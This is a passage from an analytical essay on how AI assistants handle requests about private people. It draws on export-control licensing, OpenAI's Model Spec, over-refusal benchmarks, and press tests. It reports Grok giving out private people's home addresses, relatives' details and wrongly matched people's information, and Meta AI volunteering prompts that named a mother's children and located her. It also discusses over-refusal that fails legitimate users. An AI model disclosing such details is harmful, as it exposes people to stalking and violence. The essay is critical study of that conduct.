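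BIS says the controls are meant to deter abuses, avoid contributing to civil disorder, and "distance the United States" from abuses. The third reason applies even if a refusal prevents nothing. It is one answer to the objection that a refused user will go to another service, since a provider may have reason not to give a stalker an address even if a rival will. But it is a weaker reason than preventing harm, and it shouldn't outweigh a real loss to honest users. A provider that refused whenever an answer might embarrass it would fail those users to protect its own reputation.

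### The 2024 proposal on face recognition

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed adding face recognition to the crime-control list. It argued that AI face recognition lets states track and detain people, and infer their ethnicity or religion, at a scale that would once have taken thousands of hours of manual work. People's practical obscurity had depended largely on how much work this took.

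The idea went back to a public consultation in 2020. Of the 22 responses, 11 favoured controls based on end-uses and end-users over a list of controlled products. Exporters pointed out that the products are widespread and have many uses, so a list would cover too much and soon be out of date. Carmakers, for example, were developing face recognition for keyless entry. BIS proposed both kinds of control.

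The list would have covered face recognition systems and software for matching faces, but not software that only detects that a face is present or checks whether someone may unlock a phone or enter a building. The explanatory text described the target as systems for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the proposed legal wording named "facial recognition systems" without that limit. Exporters would have needed a licence for most of the world, but not for NATO allies, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, according to the National Law Review.

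The other half of the proposal concerned "foreign-security end users", bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force. The term included local police and private contractors doing such work, but not ordinary fire, ambulance and rescue services. Sellers would have needed a licence to supply anything on the US control list to these users in countries under a US arms embargo or countries that Washington regards as sponsors of terrorism. BIS expected the whole proposal to lead to fewer than 200 additional licence applications.

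The proposal was still not in force two years later. In a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026), six members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Secretary on 25 August 2026 to make it final. They wrote that the law still didn't stop companies from exporting face recognition to security agencies in countries such as China and Russia for domestic surveillance. They also wanted the final rule to cover technology that sorts people by race, sex or ethnicity, and foreign surveillance companies to swear to their American suppliers that they have no intelligence or security clients outside a list of trusted countries.

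The delay had several possible causes. According to Miller & Chevalier, the bureau was relatively inactive from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, had heavy staff turnover, went through a long government shutdown, and retreated from some other proposed restrictions.

Even if BIS had adopted the proposal, it would probably not have covered a general-purpose assistant as such, because its software entry was again limited to "specially designed" software. But US export powers can reach such a model by other routes. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic, the company behind Claude, shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Shutting down a whole model is far too blunt a way to deal with requests about private people.

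### What a provider can find out

In a chat, the assistant has the conversation and the provider has the account information, but some of what a licensing officer would want to know is available to neither.

| Licensing question | What the assistant can know during a chat | What the provider can know from the account | What neither can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the product do? | Which tools it has and what its answer would reveal | How other users have misused the same capability | What else the user already has to combine with the answer |
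| Who is the end-user? | What the user writes about themselves | A name, a business registration or a verified ID, if the provider collects them | Who is really typing, and what history they have with the person |
| What is the end-use? | The stated reason and any hostile remarks | A business customer's declared purpose and earlier questions about the same person | The user's true intention, now or next month |
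| Where will it go? | Places the user mentions | The billing country and approximate location | Who else will see the answer |
| What did the seller know? | Warnings in this conversation | Earlier warnings and complaints about the account | Threats or court orders that nobody has reported to the provider |
| What conditions or later checks apply? | Whether it can leave out the most dangerous detail | Whether the account later shows signs of misuse | What the user does offline with an answer they already have |

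The entries under "what neither can know" include most of the facts that would distinguish a worried sister from a violent husband. The provider can gather more information about the user, but each method has its own weakness.

A business customer can declare its purpose in a contract, much as a foreign buyer signs an end-use statement. The provider can check that the company exists and hold it to that purpose. Microsoft also approves customers before they can use its face recognition. A declared purpose can be false, and US enforcement cases include front companies and falsified end-user statements. Even an honest company may have an employee or user who looks up a former girlfriend.

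Governments have begun to expect checks of this kind from companies that sell remote access to computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, requires data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns them. It is meant to keep companies from China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of advanced computing power. These checks are practical because few customers buy computing on that scale, but investigating everyone who asks a chatbot a question would be much harder.

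Checking account history requires no paperwork from honest users and shows what people do as well as what they claim. Ten questions in a week about one private person's workplace, car and daily routine are more informative than any stated purpose. But the same pattern can come from a biographer, a process server or a woman trying to find out whether her attacker has moved nearby. A user can also open a new account or divide the questions among several services, so that no single account contains the full pattern.

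### Identity checks

Some providers now ask certain users to prove who they are. Anthropic began doing this for some Claude accounts in April 2026 and set out the terms in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Users show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. The system turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the document.

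An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the identity verification requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged for possible violations but not banned. It gave them a way to appeal instead of losing access. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes wider use, including for access to certain capabilities and during routine checks of the platform. Organisations have to give their legal name, address and registration number.

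An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, gives the police someone to look for after a crime, and probably deters people who would misbehave only if nobody could trace them. But the provider learns who is asking, not why, and a violent man can hold a valid passport. In export licensing, a name is useful because an official can compare it with the Entity List and with years of reports on a ministry's conduct. No comparable public record exists for private individuals, and it would be alarming if AI companies compiled one.

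Many honest users would also have to go through a check. If the million monthly address requests in the earlier example each came from a different user, 100 of those users would mean harm. An automatic rule that flagged 80 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would lead the provider to demand identification from about 10,000 honest users along with the 80 dangerous ones. Most of the 80 would then pass, since their documents are genuine.

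The check would be a nuisance for most of the 10,000, but for a reporter investigating a police unit, it would link a legal name to a list of questions that shows whom the reporter suspects and perhaps who the source is. Anthropic states that it doesn't use the identity data to train its models and that Persona, the outside company that runs the checks, holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic also states that it may have to disclose verification data in response to valid legal process. That exception is normal for a company that obeys the law, but some reporters and dissidents need to avoid the authorities.

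A user also has to trust the outside company. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then dropped it after users objected. The Next Web also reports a security incident that left about 2,500 Persona files accessible, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. If face data leaks, people can't change their face as they would a password. It is also awkward for a provider to collect face templates in order to stop its users from identifying strangers.

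The document rules shut out some of the people with the best reasons for caution. Anthropic does not accept expired documents, temporary paper IDs or digital IDs. An exile whose government won't renew a passport, or an asylum seeker with only temporary papers, may be unable to pass even if willing to give their name. They can appeal, but only by explaining their situation to a company they may not trust.

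If a provider flagged accounts for repeated questions about the same person, investigative reporters doing their ordinary work would be among the first flagged, along with stalkers. Some reporters will stop asking as soon as they learn that such a check is possible, so it does damage even without a leak or a court order.

Identity checks are therefore a poor requirement for ordinary questions about people. The assistant should give anonymous users any information that is safe to give a stranger, such as a minister's voting record or the name of a large company's owner. It should withhold a private home address even from verified users, unless it has better evidence of a legitimate need than the identity check. A check makes more sense for a capability that the provider would otherwise offer to nobody, such as matching faces in bulk, because users who decline the check can still use everything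 else.

A newspaper could further protect its reporters' anonymity by holding the account itself and vouching for its staff, so the provider knows the institution but not which reporter is asking. Freelancers and dissidents, who have no institution to vouch for them, would still have to choose between staying anonymous and using the restricted capability.

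## OpenAI's written rule on private information

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes a rule for requests about people that doesn't depend on knowing who the user is. In the 27 October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to decline requests for people's private or sensitive details, even if anyone could already find them on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the assistant should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm, and it should cite a source for personal data where it can.

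That wording is incompatible with the view that anyone may use whatever is public. The rule is also unusually rigid. OpenAI gives every instruction in the Spec a level of authority, and this one has the highest, "root". Users can't override it, nor can businesses that build products on the model, nor can OpenAI's own instructions for a particular product. Those product instructions can relax the rule on erotica, which is one level lower. An export licence, by contrast, lets an approved buyer get what others can't.

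The examples below come from the October 2025 edition of the Spec, which OpenAI has revised at least three times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes of December 2025 and August 2026. Most concern teenagers and none concern privacy, though both entries also mention small unlisted edits. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar" (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

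### The mayor, the estate agents and the employees

If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the assistant should give the contact details of the mayor's office. OpenAI marks a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation of the Spec. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the assistant should decline whatever the user's reason, because that number isn't part of her public role. It should offer the office details again or, if the user explains why they want to reach her, help in going through official channels.

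The next user wants a list of estate agents who sell homes in Plano, Texas. The agents hold no public office, but the assistant should list them with their contact details because they advertise so that strangers will call. In terms of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, an enquiry from a house buyer is the flow of information the agents intended. The example also shows that aggregation isn't always wrong, since the assistant collects facts from many places into one list and the people on it would probably be pleased.

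In the third example, a user wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme and asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI thinks the assistant would be wrong to refuse flatly, because starting a conversation with Acme is a reasonable aim. It also thinks the assistant would be wrong to set out to compile the list from several public sites and fill the gaps with guesses. Instead, the assistant should withhold the personal details, even those that have leaked online, and suggest a better way to approach the company, which is the same solution as passing a message to the old schoolmate.

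The Acme request is too easy to offer much guidance, since hardly anyone would defend handing over credit card numbers. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the 2026 edition for having "overdetermined answers" that don't help with difficult cases, and the same is true of this older example. Suppose the user had asked only for the names and work emails of Acme's staff. In the approved answer, the assistant refuses to provide home addresses and phone numbers but doesn't mention emails. The answer that OpenAI rejects includes working out people's email addresses but also hunting for their homes, so it is unclear whether the emails alone would have been a problem. Reporters routinely contact former employees of companies under investigation, but they can't tell from this example whether the assistant would help.

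The three examples suggest that context matters only in deciding whether a fact is private, and that once a fact counts as private, no context can justify disclosing it. Sigmund Freud's old home in Vienna is now a museum, so the rule doesn't apply to its address. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the context includes who is asking. In Nissenbaum's theory it always does, because a hospital trying to reach a patient's next of kin is in a different position from a stranger. If an assistant took that view, users with good reasons for asking could use them to argue that the fact wasn't private in their case. Otherwise, the hospital would get the same answer as the stranger.

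### Material the user already has

The main exception is for material that users supply themselves. For example, if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with only the names, class years and phone numbers, the assistant should produce it, although it would refuse to look up the same numbers on the web.

The exception covers translating, summarising, classifying and similar work. OpenAI reasons that reformatting a document adds very little risk if the user already has it, and that plenty of simpler tools could do the job. The assistant may use only what is in the user's input, without adding restricted material or filling in missing parts. A link or a title isn't enough, because the assistant would then have to fetch the content. The assistant should presume that the user has the right to share the file. OpenAI relies on its monitoring systems to deal with misuse, partly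 because the model often doesn't have enough information to judge.

The principle is that an assistant is responsible for what its answer adds. It is a good principle, and it matches a question in the State Department's guidance about whether the buyer could get the same capability elsewhere. It also protects some valuable work, such as sorting and translating a leaked file for a reporter or tidying a charity's list of donors. A blackmailer with a stolen file gets the same help, but already has the private information, which is the most dangerous part.

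The reasoning is weaker when the user supplies many scattered facts instead of one document. Suppose a man pastes in two years of a former girlfriend's public posts and asks for a summary of where she usually is on each day of the week. The summary would give him a timetable he didn't have before, even though every fact in it comes from his own input and summarising is on OpenAI's list of permitted tasks. He had several hundred remarks about trains, classes and coffee, which he might never have had the patience to work through. The summary would end her practical obscurity, much as releasing the FBI's rap sheet would have ended its subject's in *Reporters Committee*.

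An assistant could refuse under other parts of the Spec. The ban on filling in missing parts might apply if the timetable requires inference, and the rule against helping with illicit acts applies if he has shown that he means to follow her. Neither fits well if he says nothing about his plans and the posts state the times outright. It would be better to tie the exception to its rationale by asking whether the answer would reveal something about a person that the user couldn't readily see in the material. The exception would then cover moving a column of phone numbers into a spreadsheet, but not building a timetable from two years of posts or sorting the former students by likely religion, which adds a guess that the directory doesn't contain.

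### Why the assistant may not ask about intent

OpenAI instructs its assistant to normally assume good intentions and help when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule prevents it. The assistant should never ask users to explain their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

OpenAI's instruction not to probe for a user's intent is in the section on illicit behaviour, not in the privacy rule, and is illustrated with a geometry question. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius, the assistant should answer, since the calculation is in school textbooks. If the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build it, the assistant should refuse the same calculation. If the user hasn't mentioned such a plan, asking whether they have one counts as a violation.

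The ban has a limited effect on requests about people. The assistant withholds a private home address whatever the reason, so it doesn't need to ask for the reason. It also doesn't need to ask a user who has already revealed a harmful purpose, like the man in the earlier gym example. That leaves requests for facts that aren't private but could still help someone with bad intentions, such as where a named estate agent is holding an open house on Sunday.

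The best argument for the ban is that an assistant can't check a user's stated reason for asking, which anyone could make up. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people a month ask questions of this middle kind, that 100 of them mean harm, and that the assistant asks everyone why they want to know. If 90 of the 100 lie well enough to pass, and 5% of the honest users fail because they explain themselves badly or don't want to explain, the assistant stops 10 dangerous people and turns away about 50,000 honest ones. Even if it stopped half of the dangerous users, it would still turn away about 1,000 honest people for each one.

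Some people have good reasons not to explain why they want information, the same reasons they have for not showing a passport. A reporter, for example, would have to reveal the story. Asking also treats everyone as a suspect, and people who write fluent, professional English would probably find it easier to give an acceptable answer.

Asking users why they want the information has some advantages. A provider could close the account of someone whose later questions contradict their stated purpose, though this is a much weaker deterrent than the prosecution a buyer risks by signing a false end-use statement. Being asked may also make someone who is acting on impulse stop and think. If the assistant doesn't ask, it may guess the user's purpose from the tone of a message or from earlier conversations, and the user can't correct a wrong guess. Such guessing could become more common. Newsroom America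 reports that the October 2026 edition has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. Memory could help an assistant notice that a user has asked ten questions about the same private person, but it could also lead the assistant to distrust a user for months because of one angry remark about a colleague.

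On balance, the ban is right for an open chat. As the mayor example shows, the question is better used to find a safer way to meet the user's need after the assistant has decided what it won't disclose. The ban still lets a provider ask business customers about their purpose when they apply for access.

### No exception for a good cause

The Spec's rules on restricted and sensitive content also have no "good cause" exception for reasons that users volunteer. Under these rules, the assistant shouldn't supply new material of this kind even for "seemingly legitimate research or analysis purposes". Private information about people counts as restricted content, as do instructions for making weapons.

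The word "seemingly" matters because anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the assistant can't verify it. Asking users whether they are researchers is therefore pointless, and if the claim worked, refused users would soon learn to make it to get the most dangerous answers. A real researcher can also do harm without meaning to, since a file of home addresses can leak from a university as easily as from anywhere else.

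The rule has little effect on researchers who already have data, because the exception for supplied material lets them use the assistant to classify and summarise it. It mainly hinders people at the start of their work. For example, a researcher may want to know whether data brokers delete judges' home addresses when asked. The assistant can help design the study and analyse the results, but it can't do the tedious work of looking for the addresses. A university may be able to pay someone to do that, but a freelance reporter probably can't.

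OpenAI should consider who is harmed by a refusal, but an absolute rule leaves no room for that in individual cases. An absolute rule is still better for a private person's home address, because disclosing it can cause severe harm. It is less convincing for the much broader category of "sensitive" information. A police chief's old conviction for assault is sensitive, but the town has an interest in knowing about it. The rule lets the assistant share facts about public figures if disclosure is unlikely to cause harm, and disclosing the conviction may well end the chief's career. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean that kind of harm and should say so, because the rule could otherwise lead a cautious model to protect officials from accurate reporting.

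An exception for approved institutions would avoid most of these problems, since the provider could check a newspaper or a university before giving it wider access. But because the privacy rule is at root level, OpenAI would have to change the rule to grant such access, rather than just give the model special instructions for that customer.

### What the companies forbid their users to do

The Spec describes the model's behaviour. OpenAI treats its usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as separate layers, and other providers also have policies that prohibit certain uses. The companies revise these texts often, so this comparison uses versions from 2024 and 2025.

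OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid users from aggregating, monitoring, profiling or distributing people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also forbid creating face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, including guessing their sensitive attributes. Anthropic's similar policy of September 2025 bans collecting private information, such as non-public contact details and biometric data, without permission. It also bans tracking someone's location without consent, including by face recognition.

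Google's December 2024 policy is shorter. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. The second prohibition adds little where the law requires no consent. xAI's January 2025 policy, which covered Grok, addressed this through a general ban on violating a person's privacy.

Requiring consent makes sense for a face recognition database but is awkward for journalism, since an arms dealer won't authorise a profile of his business and a reporter who asks him first may lose the story. Google's policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. That comes close to the good-cause exception that OpenAI denies its model. The two positions can be reconciled because an employee reviewing an account can ask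 for evidence and take a week to decide, which makes a public-interest exception workable there even if it would be too easy to abuse in a chat.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request the assistant should have met. In OpenAI's examples, over-refusing by withholding the mayor's office number is as much a violation as disclosing her mobile number. It is harder to find out how often assistants over-refuse questions about people.

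The best-known early test is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Two of the ten types of harmless prompt concern privacy: questions about real information already in the public domain, and questions about the private details of fictional characters. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless prompts when it ran with Meta's standard safety instructions.

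XSTest was useful for exposing models that reacted to words like "address" regardless of whose address it was. It can't measure the harms that matter most here. A model that discusses a cartoon character's medical records may still refuse to help a process server, and prompts about fictional people can't settle whether it should. Each type has 25 prompts, so a single refusal changes the score for that type by four percentage points.

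More recently, OpenAI tested its own models on 596 short conversations covering every section of the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Another model scored each answer's compliance five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passed if the median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o, an older model, passed in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. OpenAI has released newer models since.

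These figures are weak evidence about privacy. The tests range from bomb-making to haiku, and the 596 conversations are spread over 225 points of the Spec, an average of fewer than three each. The tests also leave out images and trick questions, so they don't include photographs of strangers, where refusing to name a face is a separate problem. GPT-5 Thinking did the scoring and also came top. The researchers checked their scoring guides against human judgements, but a model may still be lenient towards answers that resemble its own.

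Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation comes up in real use. In privacy cases, a combined compliance score also counts wrongful refusals and wrongful disclosures together. A model that refused to give the mayor's office number would lose the same mark as one that disclosed her mobile number, although the second mistake is much worse for the mayor.

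A useful test would report the two error rates separately, using pairs of requests that differ in a single fact: an office number or a personal one, an estate agent's business line or home address, a directory the user has uploaded or one the assistant would have to find. It should also include requests from reporters, researchers and process servers. People from those professions should judge whether the answers are useful, because an assistant can fail these users without refusing if it offers an alternative that doesn't work.

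## Home addresses on request: the Grok test of December 2025

In December 2025 the technology news site Futurism ran a rough test of wrongful disclosure, the more dangerous of those two errors. Its reporters typed the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version of Grok. Some prompts were just a name and the word "address". Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that ten answers gave the person's correct current home address, seven gave an old one and four gave a correct workplace.

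In a dozen other cases, Grok gave addresses and personal details that belonged to someone else. Often it listed several people with similar names and asked for more information to narrow the search. It flatly declined only once. (The counts add up to 34, so one answer probably falls into two groups.)

The reporters had asked only for an address, but Grok frequently added current phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. One answer named several of a person's children. These additions expose people nobody asked about, and an attacker could use a parent's address to trace someone who has moved to get away. Twice, Grok offered two versions of such a list and let the reporters choose. If xAI trains its models on these choices, as chatbot companies commonly do, users who pick the fuller list make Grok more likely to produce lists like it.

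The test was small, and Dupré doesn't explain how the reporters chose the names. Even if they had been a random sample of Americans, ten correct addresses out of 33 would fit a true rate from about 17% to 47%. The near-absence of refusals is much firmer evidence. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparably simple requests on privacy grounds, so xAI could presumably have made Grok do the same. Dupré doesn't report anyone using Grok's answers to hurt a person.

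### xAI's silence and later tests

xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. Its acceptable use policy goes further than the general ban on violating privacy and prohibits "stalking, doxing, or phishing", according to ConductAtlas, a site that records such documents. But Grok's model card, which describes the model's safeguards, didn't list requests for personal information among the harmful requests that its filters should reject. xAI had therefore prohibited its users from doing something that its own product would do for them.

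In a follow-up that week, Dupré found that Grok helped not only with ambiguous requests but also with ones that were plainly about stalking. In February 2026, Grok reportedly disclosed an adult performer's legal name and birth date publicly without being asked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*. The performer had worked to keep both private, and said that impersonators then began using the legal name. The entry rests on a single report.

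A small test in May 2026 had almost the opposite result from Futurism's. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) described asking five assistants for the author's own phone number. ChatGPT gave an old number and, when asked, an old home address, apparently from a records request Novak filed with a federal agency in 2016. Asked for another number, it gave one for a different man of the same name. Giving out these details seems to break OpenAI's rule against disclosing private details that are already on the web. Grok refused, even when Novak claimed it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Perplexity and Gemini also refused.

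Novak's result doesn't show that xAI had fixed the problem. Novak asked Grok for a phone number, not an address, and tried only one name, a journalist's. Nobody appears to have publicly repeated the 33-name test. Better figures may come from the University of Washington. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab, mentions continuing research on how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

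Wrong answers also do harm. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two assistants had listed his personal number for pharmacies and other businesses. A man who wrongly believes he has found his former wife's home is far more dangerous to whoever opens the door than someone trying to reach a pharmacy is to the engineer. About a third of Grok's answers in the December test concerned the wrong person.

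### Refusing the address but naming the source

An assistant can withhold an address and still explain where to look for it. Sherman (2026) tested this for EPIC, an American privacy organisation, in *Dear Chatbots* by asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused. These refusals are weaker evidence than those Futurism reported, because the question named nobody and there was no address to withhold.

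Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find someone's address. Gemini named several people-search sites, which are data brokers that sell reports on individuals to the public, and described public records that contain addresses. ChatGPT gave similar categories with more warnings, and named no brokers until Sherman asked for the top ten. Sherman prefers ChatGPT's answer because it made the user take one more step. That step makes a real but small difference, since typing another question takes a few seconds.

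Naming a broker is still different from giving an address. A list of people-search sites is the same for every user and reveals nothing about any particular person. Some of the people who need the list most are trying to hide, such as a woman who has left a violent partner. She has to know which companies sell her address before she can ask them to remove it, and an assistant that refused to name brokers would fail her. A user who gets only the name of a site must still find the right record and usually pay for it, and the record may be missing because the person has opted out.

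Sherman worries that these obstacles are low. If a user has just asked for a named woman's address, a refusal followed by a list of brokers delays him by a few minutes. The assistant should therefore take the earlier request into account, as it would a hostile remark. It can answer a general question about brokers in full, but after refusing to locate a particular private person, it should suggest a route on which someone may question the user. ChatGPT's answer included lawyers, process servers, courts and licensed investigators, but anyone can buy data from brokers without vetting, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A user could still open a new conversation and ask for brokers in general. Preventing that would mean withholding the list from everyone, including people who want their own records removed.

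### The argument that the address is available anyway

Grok's defenders could fairly reply that much of what it disclosed was already for sale. Sherman points out that some of the addresses in Futurism's screenshots were attributed to a data broker. Krebs (2024), in *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris*, found related people-search sites charging $34.99 a month for access to their reports. Dupré acknowledges that such brokers generally don't violate federal privacy law. Novak adds that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's phone number and address to every home. On this argument, refusing these requests hurts honest users who can't afford a broker's fee, without stopping stalkers who can pay it.

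The first weakness in the argument is that it overlooks the effort and expense of finding a record. Sherman notes that seeing a paper record in a filing cabinet takes a visit to a government building and perhaps a wait, while searching a broker's website takes only a name and perhaps an approximate age. Brokers had therefore already destroyed much of people's practical obscurity, and a free assistant removes the remaining expense.

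An assistant can also find an address faster than a person searching by hand. Dupré describes people-search sites as crowded and hard to read, and Grok as remarkably efficient at sorting through them. This speed matters more when the person asking is drunk or has just lost a custody hearing, and might otherwise have given up or calmed down before finding the right record. It makes little difference to someone who has planned an attack for months.

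According to Dupré, Grok also cross-referenced brokers' data with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. The old phone book gave one address in one city, without children's names or previous addresses. But brokers combine records too. Krebs found that a typical Radaris report includes past and present addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, plus relatives' addresses and phone numbers. Grok may have copied some of its lists of relatives from such a report. Dupré doesn't compare Grok's answers with brokers' reports on the same 33 people, so we can't tell from the test how much Grok added.

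If a stalker can easily get the address from a broker, so can most people with a good reason to want it. Availability elsewhere therefore reduces the harm a refusal does to honest users as well as the good it does, so it can't by itself justify disclosure. The argument for disclosure is strongest for an address that the person has published for strangers to use, such as a shop's, and weakest when the assistant had to work out the answer from several sources.

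More than a dozen American states have laws to shield the home addresses and phone numbers of officials such as judges and police officers. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's in October 2026 because it restricted speech based on its content and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech* reports that several people-search companies are suing over a Connecticut law that lets people delete online profiles containing their personal information. These free-speech objections limit what a state can forbid, but a company can still decide that its own assistant won't give out home addresses.

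### Data brokers in stalking and attacks

Sherman writes that abusive people have used people-search sites for decades to find, stalk and sometimes murder their victims, most of them women. Sherman gives no figures, and good ones would be hard to collect because victims often don't learn how an attacker found them.

Even a heavily investigated case can leave the question open. In June 2025 a gunman shot two Minnesota state lawmakers and their spouses at their homes, killing one of the lawmakers and her husband. The Department of Justice's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* reports that he also went to the homes of two other elected officials but didn't reach either official. *Suspect in Minnesota shootings listed 45 officials in notebook* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) reported that notebooks in the suspect's car listed more than 45 state and federal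 officials and 11 people-search sites. According to an FBI affidavit, he identified such sites as part of his preparation.

The suspect's notebooks listed people-search sites, and Senator Ron Wyden said the suspect had allegedly used data brokers as a key part of the plot. But 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* cautions that the list doesn't prove he used those sites to find his victims, since the murdered lawmaker's address was on her campaign website. The Minnesota Star Tribune also found it unclear whether he had used them or other public sources.

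The number of officials on the list may matter more to a provider than where their addresses came from. Looking up 45 people by hand takes hours, and an assistant with web search could do much of that work from a single message. A request for many officials' home addresses is also unusual, so monitoring is more likely to catch it than a request for the address of one old schoolmate.

### When the assistant starts the search

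In the Grok test, a person had to ask, but in September 2026 Meta's assistant suggested the questions itself. An American mother had posted a video of herself and her young daughter singing in the car. When she looked at it later on Facebook, Meta AI was offering the clickable question "Who's the child passenger?"

When the mother clicked, Meta's AI named both of her daughters, including the one who wasn't in the video. According to *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026), she said her own posts on the account didn't name the children. The assistant had apparently assembled the answer from years of posts, mostly by relatives such as grandparents. It then suggested questions about the daughters' ages and where the mother lived. She said it went on to work out her location by connecting old posts about former homes with newer ones.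 She also believes it showed a photograph she had deleted years before, though she admits she doesn't know how the system works.

According to Tech Times UK (2026), Meta told Yahoo Tech that the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts and that its answers used information the user could already access. The company conceded that the mother shouldn't have received these prompts. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) reports that the company had "missed the mark" and fixed the problem.

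Meta's defence is another version of the argument from availability. It doesn't address the mother's complaint, which was about aggregation, though it would be a good answer to a complaint that the assistant had opened private posts to strangers. She had known about her relatives' posts for years, but hadn't realised that a machine could turn them into a profile of her children. It is unclear what a stranger would have received from the same prompts. Even if the assistant followed every privacy setting, a former partner who was still connected to the grandmother on Facebook could have seen a great deal.

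Suggesting the question also weakens the usual defence that the user is responsible. A provider that answers a request can point to the user's need, but here the product suggested the question before anyone had expressed a need. An idle viewer who would never have thought to look for a child's name might click out of curiosity. In due diligence terms, Meta would be causing the harm to the child's privacy, not just contributing to what a user did. Providers can prevent this by never suggesting questions that identify or locate private people. This would cause almost no inconvenience to honest users, since anyone with a real need can still type the question.

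### What someone with a good reason could still get

Refusing to give addresses is harder on people who have a good reason to ask. A tenant suing a former landlord for a deposit has to get the court papers to him. The assistant can help write the claim, explain the court's delivery rules and suggest a process server, whose job includes finding people. If nobody can find the landlord, it can also explain how to ask the court for another way to deliver the papers. But if the deposit was only a few hundred dollars, the process server's fee may take much of what the tenant hopes to recover.

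Someone looking for a brother after twenty years could send a message through a relative or a family-tracing charity, and ChatGPT offered to help Sherman draft one. This works badly if the person has no other family or the brother is too ill to reply. If there is reason to fear for the brother's safety, the assistant could also help prepare a report to the police, who can check on him without revealing where he lives.

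A prospective tenant checking a landlord usually doesn't need the landlord's home address. They have the address of the flat and want to know whether the person offering it owns it. The assistant can explain how to check the property register, or look up the landlord's company and any licence the city requires. If it finds that a small landlord runs the business from home, it can confirm that the name matches and leave out the address. Yes-or-no answers aren't always safe, though, because confirming to a stalker that a woman lives at a particular address tells him where to find her.

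For professionals, office addresses are often enough, and ChatGPT offered those too. In Novak's test, Gemini refused to give the phone number but similarly suggested email addresses that Novak had made public.

### Severity and the licensing questions

On the UN Principles' severity test, the possible harm is as grave and as hard to undo as in the schoolmate case, and it reaches more people because Grok also exposed relatives and strangers with similar names. The answers to the licensing questions offer little in xAI's favor. The end-user could be anyone who opened a free website, and users did not have to state an end-use, since a prompt could be as short as a name and one more word. Grok attached no conditions to its answers and often disclosed more than the user had requested. xAI might have pleaded ignorance before December 2025, but Futurism's questions then gave it a specific warning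 of the kind that would oblige an exporter to investigate. Because so little was known about the user and someone else could be gravely harmed, Grok should have refused to give any private person's current home address.

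## Naming a face: approved customers, blind users and smart glasses

Futurism's reporters needed a name before Grok could give them an address. A man who has only photographed a stranger on a train doesn't know her name, but face recognition can supply it, and he can then run the same searches.

### How face recognition works

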